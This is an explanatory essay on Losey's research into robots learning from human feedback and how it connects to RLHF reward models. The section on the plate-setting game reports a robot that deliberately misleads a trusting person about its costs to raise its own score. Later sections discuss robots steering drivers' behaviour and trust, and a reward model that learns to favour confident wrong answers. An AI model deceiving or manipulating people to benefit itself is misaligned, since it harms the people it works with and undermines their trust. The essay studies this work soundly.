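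The coffee example contains one of these reversals. A person who wants the cup upright and has β = 5 is exactly as likely to produce any given spill as a person who wants to spill and has β = −5, which means reliably picking the worst option by their own standards. No number of demonstrations can tell these two people apart. Jonnavittula and Losey get an answer by requiring β to be zero or more, which assumes that people don't reliably act against their own goals.

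Their treatment of the choice set is another such assumption. They write that robots should "give human teachers credit for what they cannot demonstrate", which is a view about how to treat people that a robot could not discover from joystick data. Counter-BC relies on simplicity, but it also relies heavily on the assumption that people err by less than Δ. Without that limit, the simplest policy may have nothing to do with the task.

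Losey had already tried to have the robot learn part of its model of the human. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a person who points to a short screw so that a robot can sort a pile into short and long. If the person picked the longest screw that still counts as short, that screw's length marks the boundary. If they picked a short screw at random, the boundary could be much higher.

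Their robot keeps a joint belief about the objective θ and the teaching strategy φ, and updates it after each action *u*:

$$b^{t+1}(\theta, \phi) \propto b^{t}(\theta, \phi)\, \pi(u^t \mid x^t; \theta, \phi)$$

Here *x* is the situation and π is the probability that a person with that objective and strategy would act this way. If someone keeps pointing to screws of about the same length, they are probably marking the boundary. In simulation, this robot sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy, even when it started with a wrong guess about how common each strategy was.

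Losey and O'Malley then simulated teachers on small grids whose demonstrations leaned towards nearby squares with high or low rewards. The robot that inferred the teacher's leaning lost less reward than robots that assumed an extreme leaning in either direction. The researchers did not compare it with a robot using the standard noisily rational model, which assumes no leaning, so its advantage over usual practice is unclear.

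When the teachers were nearly optimal, the robot could not tell apart those who leaned towards high rewards, because their demonstrations looked alike, but this did little harm to its behaviour. The more important limitations are that Losey and O'Malley chose the possible strategies in advance and that every simulated teacher was trying to convey the true objective. They acknowledge that a real person's strategy may not be among those they chose.

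Their method therefore answers a narrower question than Armstrong and Mindermann's. If the designer lists a few plausible ways of teaching, a person's behaviour can often show which one they are using, but it cannot show that the list is right. Losey's methods do not refute the objection, because they depend on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. The experiments test whether particular assumptions work for particular tasks.

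The same difficulty arises for single features. In the model used in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, each feature has a weight θᵢ and a number βᵢ for how carefully the person attends to it, and only their product affects the demonstrations. A person who does not care about the laptop therefore looks the same to the robot as one who cares but was concentrating on the cup. The robot in that paper asks the person about the feature, which helps if people attend to it once the robot has mentioned it. This is another assumption about people, but an easy one to accept.

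### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

Losey's other remedy is to help people teach better by showing them what the robot has learned. The robot has to compress this into a few signals, such as vibrations or lights. Losey proposes choosing signals that maximise the mutual information between the person's actions and the robot's weights:

$$I(u_H; \theta \mid x) = H(u_H \mid x) - H(u_H \mid x, \theta)$$

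*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and θ again stands for the weights of the policy network. The first term measures how unpredictable the teacher's actions are in a given situation, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows what the robot has learned. If people teach the same way whatever the robot knows, the two terms are equal and the signals have had no effect. If they demonstrate grasping when the robot is unsure how to grasp, and pouring when it is unsure how to pour, the difference is large.

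The robot can use this measure without knowing what the person wants to teach. But the measure only shows whether people respond to what the robot has learned, so a signal that reliably led them to give the wrong kind of help would also score well.

Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, tested the principle with 11 people who guided a robot arm or walked around a room while an interface gave them signals by sound, light or touch. The interface had information that the people lacked, and it learned signals that linked their actions to that information. People did better with this interface than with an existing method and found its signals easier to understand. The study supports the principle for conveying hidden information in general, a simpler problem than conveying what a robot has learned.

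Losey's group has wrapped inflatable bags around the arms of robots that people teach by hand. The robot trains several policies on the same demonstrations and compares the actions they would take next. The bags inflate under the teacher's hands when those actions differ and deflate when they match, so the teacher can feel where the robot needs more examples without looking away from the task. But matching actions can still be wrong. If the teacher spilled coffee in every demonstration, the policies might all learn to spill it, and the bags would stay deflated.

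Communication also takes time and attention, and Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) found in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that it is not always worthwhile. They model a person and a robot building a block tower together. The person does not know whether the robot can reach every block or only the small ones nearby. A robot that can reach every block could prove it by picking up a large one, but in some cases the pair can expect a higher score if both kinds of robot behave identically, so that the person can't tell which kind they are working with.

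This was more likely when the interaction was short or the person was slow to learn from the robot's actions. In studies with 43 people, participants in short interactions scored higher with the robot that revealed nothing than with the transparent one, and they rated the two about equally. In his 2025 review, Losey says more generally that communication is not worthwhile when it could barely improve performance or when people struggle to understand the signals. He describes these as edge cases and says that most of his group's experiments favour communication. Both partners in the tower game knew the objective from the start, so the result does not cover a person teaching a robot that has learned the wrong objective.

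## How this relates to reward learning and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models on human judgement. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The reward model learns from people's picks by nearly the same arithmetic that Losey's robot arm uses to learn from a push.

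### A push as a comparison

Someone who bends the arm's path from ξ_r to ξ_h shows that they prefer ξ_h. RLHF usually models such choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability of this preference as

$$P = \sigma(\theta \cdot \Delta\Phi), \qquad \Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)$$

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β set to 1. To learn from the choice, the robot changes θ in the direction that raises the logarithm of P fastest:

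$$\nabla_\theta \log P = (1 - P)\,\Delta\Phi$$

Losey's update adds αΔΦ to the weights, so it moves them in the same direction but omits the factor 1 − P. That factor shrinks towards zero as the learner grows confident about the choice.

This comparison is derived from the two formulas, and Losey has not stated it. In the 2021 article, Losey and colleagues instead connect their update to older methods. One is the Preference Perceptron, from research on systems that learn from a user's slight improvements to what they offer. It has the same update rule, except that the improved path differs from the robot's at a single point.

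The Gaussian approximation in their derivation removes the factor. Apart from the effort penalty, the approximation makes the probability of the bent path proportional to e^(θ·ΔΦ). In the Bradley–Terry model, that quantity is the odds, P/(1 − P). The log-odds rise at a constant rate however large they get, so only the robot's prior limits how far the weights move.

The missing factor has a limited effect when the robot replans after every push. If the planner finds the best path under the robot's current weights, the bent path cannot score higher, so P is at most ½ and the factor is between ½ and 1. In the earlier example of the tipped mug, P is 0.49, and the Bradley–Terry step moves the weights from (0, 0.5) to about (0.10, 0.47), while Losey's step moves them to (0.2, 0.45). A larger learning rate would make up most of the difference.

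The factor matters more in RLHF, where the learner usually trains on a stored set of comparisons. Without it, pairs the reward model already predicts correctly would change the weights as much as pairs it gets wrong.

### Other behaviour as choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides pushing and comparing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of them as choices. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and someone who lined up the shoes by the door could have left them in a heap. To learn from such a choice, the robot needs a choice set *C*, which contains the options the person had, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot can then model the choice with the same Boltzmann formula used for demonstrations, scoring each option by the reward of the behaviour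 that ψ assigns to it.

For a comparison, *C* holds two paths and ψ leaves them unchanged. For a push, *C* holds every push the person could have given, and ψ is the smooth bend that Losey and O'Malley developed. For the off switch, pressing it stands for a path that stops there, so the robot learns that standing still was better than what it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues list the 2017 method of Bajcsy, Losey and their co-authors as one case. They also describe a simpler version, the Bradley–Terry comparison, in which the person chooses only between the robot's path and an improved one.

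A robot can assume the wrong choice set for pushes, as it can for demonstrations, because nobody records which pushes the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

A shared formula also makes it easy to combine evidence, because the robot can multiply the probabilities of different pieces of feedback if they are independent once the reward is fixed. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Erdem Bıyık, Losey and colleagues have a robot form a rough belief about the reward from demonstrations and then ask the person to choose between behaviours. The robot picks questions that are informative but easy to answer. Jeon and colleagues found support for this order in simulation. When their learner could request the kind of feedback with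 the highest expected information, demonstrations were best early on, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later.

### One network for three kinds of feedback

Bıyık and colleagues' robot still needed a designer to list the features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) replace the weighted list of features with a neural network that scores each state. This is the closest to RLHF of Losey's methods described here.

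They turn every kind of feedback into pairs. A demonstration has no rival, so the robot makes some by adding smooth random bends to it, and it trains the network to score the original higher. With a correction, the robot considers only the stretch the person changed, which should beat both the robot's own version of that stretch and random bends of the corrected one. A preference is already a pair. If ξ⁺ is the better path and ξ⁻ the worse, each pair adds

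$$-\log \frac{e^{R_\theta(\xi^+)}}{e^{R_\theta(\xi^+)} + e^{R_\theta(\xi^-)}}$$

to the loss, where θ now stands for the network's weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. Among their sources for this kind of loss, Mehta and Losey cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Paul Christiano and colleagues, an early and influential paper on RLHF.

The robot trains three of these networks. When they disagree about which of two paths is better, it can show the person both and ask. Unlike in RLHF, an optimiser then uses the reward to compute the best path directly, because reinforcement learning would have the arm try out bad paths next to a person.

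Fifteen people tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm. Each taught the arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, staying away from the user, or scooping and pouring. They used four algorithms and gave each one six inputs. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Behaviour cloning and a form of inverse reinforcement learning received six demonstrations each, and a method developed for Atari games received two demonstrations and four preferences.

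On the task of keeping away from the user, the new method had lower regret than the three methods it was compared with. On the other two tasks it beat the Atari method and inverse reinforcement learning, but Mehta and Losey report no significant advantage over behaviour cloning. Only five people taught each task. Participants thought the new method learned better than the others, but they did not find it easier to teach or show a stronger preference for giving several kinds of feedback.

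The algorithms in this study differed both in how they learned and in what feedback they received, so the study cannot show which difference helped. A simulation separates the two better because it used the new algorithm with six inputs each time and varied the kinds of feedback. Using all three kinds together worked better than using any one or two.

Further simulations show when a robot does better without a list of features. When the robot knew every relevant feature, older methods did as well as the network or better. Mehta and Losey also simulated 500 people, each of whom gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. Bıyık and colleagues' method did best when it had all three features. With one missing, it got worse as people answered more questions, because it fit every answer to the two features it still had. Collecting more feedback therefore doesn't correct a wrong model of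 what people are responding to.

Mehta and Losey acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safe behaviour around people unless a designer adds limits, such as a maximum speed. They also assume that people's inputs are better than the alternatives on average. This fails if someone errs in the same direction every time. They have not tested a remedy, but suggest that combining different kinds of feedback might help. For example, a person who cannot reach across a table will give demonstrations that stop short, but can still recognise which of two paths gets to the other side.

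### When the person plans too

In the methods so far, the robot interprets the person's actions, but the person does not plan around how the robot will interpret them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person and the robot each choose actions with the other's reasoning in mind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a game in which both players share a reward function that only the person knows. In a footnote to the 2021 article, Losey and colleagues call CIRL the most general formulation of physical human–robot interaction, because its solution gives the best behaviour for both sides. Their own POMDP solves only for the robot's behaviour and takes the person's as given.

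*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of what the robot can lose by this. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. If the person wants an L, the structure needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. If they want the other shape, the next block must go at the side. Suppose the robot assigns the other shape a probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side.

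If the robot ignores the person's planning, it calculates that someone who wants the other shape would always do this, while someone who wants the L would do it half the time. Its belief in the other shape rises only to 0.33, so it puts a block on top and completes the L. It would also have completed the L if the person had put their block on top. The person could not have stopped it at that point, even if the robot assumed they were perfectly rational.

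In the CIRL version, someone who wants the L puts the block on top because that leaves no doubt, so a block on the side suggests the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning can find an optimal solution for a certain class of these games, though CIRL is generally too slow to solve while a robot is working. Researchers also disagree about whether a robot should assume that people act to teach it, since they may not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot built on this assumption responds more readily to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate.

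A person pushing Losey's robot arm has one advantage over the block builder because they can push again before the task is over, and each push moves the weights further.

### Robots that shape the evidence

CIRL assumes that both sides want the same thing. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) examine what can happen when the two sides want different things. In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. Carrying is easy for the robot, and if the person knew this, the robot would bring all four plates. But the person has to infer how hard carrying is for the robot from what it does.

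So the robot brings one plate. A trusting person, who assumes the robot is not trying to influence them, concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. In one version of the game, the person estimates the robot's cost weight at 0.67 when it is really 0.2. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and the person's falls from 4 to 2. The robot misled the person because doing so maximised its own reward, given its model of how the person learns, and not because anyone programmed it to mislead. Losey and Sadigh suggest that assistive robots could put such behaviour to good use by getting people to do more for themselves.

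The robot in this game already knows what the person wants, so applying the result to reward learning is an inference. Suppose a second robot watched the person carry two plates and tried to learn their objective. It could conclude that the person doesn't mind carrying plates, when the first robot had led them to do it. A robot that influences people while learning from them can make the same mistake, treating behavior it caused as evidence of what they want.

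Losey's group has since studied how robots influence people over many encounters. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define influence as robot behaviour that improves the robot's performance by changing what a person does. For example, a self-driving car that starts to merge into a lane makes the driver behind slow down. After several such merges, the driver may speed up to block the car, so the robot models how its actions change the person's future strategy as well as their next move. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people driving a simulated car, this approach maintained the robot's influence over more than 25 encounters better than earlier methods did.

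Such influence can reduce trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive a simulated car while a robot car merged in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. One controller was predictable and accommodating, and drivers increasingly took advantage of it. Another was unpredictable, to make them yield. The third switched between these two behaviors and got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one. Median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the one that switched and 2 for the unpredictable one. A reward learner could wrongly infer from this yielding that drivers prefer to go slowly, when the car had made them cautious.

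Losey treats a robot's influence on people mainly as useful. In his 2025 review, he writes that it helps when learning from people, because the robot can lead them towards behaviour it knows how to respond to. This can make the interaction smoother, but the robot also sees less of what people would do without its influence.

The robot in the 2021 article does not plan for pushes, so it cannot set out to provoke ones that suit it. A robot that planned further ahead could do so. If its estimate of the reward were wrong, it would in effect have a different objective from the person, as in the plate game.

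### From robot arms to language models

Losey's robots usually learn from one person standing next to them, while an RLHF reward model usually learns from the pooled choices of many raters. Because the reward model has a single set of weights, it has to treat disagreements between raters as noise. Jeon and colleagues say that how to combine several people's preferences fairly is an open problem.

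The timing differs too. A person correcting the arm can push again if its new plan is no better. In RLHF, a rater judges a finished answer, the training happens later, and someone else may be the first to see the result. The rater also supplies less information. Jeon and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, one comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in half, whereas a correction can rule out more because the person chose it from many possible pushes.

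A reward model for language is a large network whose parameters have no labels, so its mistakes are harder to find by inspection than those in the 2021 robot's short list of weights. Mistakes in Mehta and Losey's reward network are also harder to find this way.

The most serious difference is that a rater may not know whether an answer is correct, whereas anybody can see how high the arm is holding the mug. Suppose a rater gives a weight of 1 to sounding confident and 3 to being right, and has to choose between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who can check the facts picks the wrong answer 12% of the time. A rater who can't check them judges by confidence alone and picks it 73% of the time. A reward model trained on the second rater's choices would learn to give weight to confidence and none to correctness.

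These numbers are invented, but *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes the same problem, in which a robot can't tell whether a person overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it. The robot asks about features that vary widely between demonstrations. Such a question would not help a rater who can't tell whether the answer they are rating is right.

In a recent criticism of RLHF, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that ratings of individual outputs are a poor stand-in for what people want, because they tend to neglect later consequences. They cite other researchers for this claim and do not test it themselves. Their alternative is the assistance game, in which the robot's success depends on how the whole interaction turns out.

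Dragan makes the connection with robotics directly in the abstract of an undated talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*. She argues that current methods for making large pretrained models helpful and truthful fall short because their reward models pick up confounding variables that are easier to learn than people's values, and because they misinterpret human feedback. Both faults have counterparts in the research on robot arms, such as the accidental changes people make when dragging an arm and the spills caused by limited skill with a joystick. Dragan proposes only to examine how the lessons from robotics "might transfer".

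### What Losey has said about AI alignment

Losey does not discuss RLHF or the risks of advanced AI in his 2025 review. He writes there about aligning a robot's learning, but he means fitting it to the way people teach. No title on Virginia Tech's list of his group's papers, which runs to 2026, mentions RLHF or AI alignment.

The closest statement comes from Sagheb and colleagues, with Losey as senior author. They write that AI systems have already influenced elections and consumer habits, and that recommendation systems can change people's long-term preferences, often to their detriment. They expect robots to have similar influence as they become more common, and present their framework as a step towards robots that account for their unintended effects on people's decisions. These remarks concern existing systems and ordinary robots.

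The link between Losey's research and AI alignment rests on shared methods and co-authors. Dragan worked with him on the 2017 and 2021 papers, and also worked on CIRL and reward-rational choice. Hong Jun Jeon, who was first author on *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wrote a paper with Losey the same year about helping people control robots. None of this shows what Losey thinks about advanced AI.
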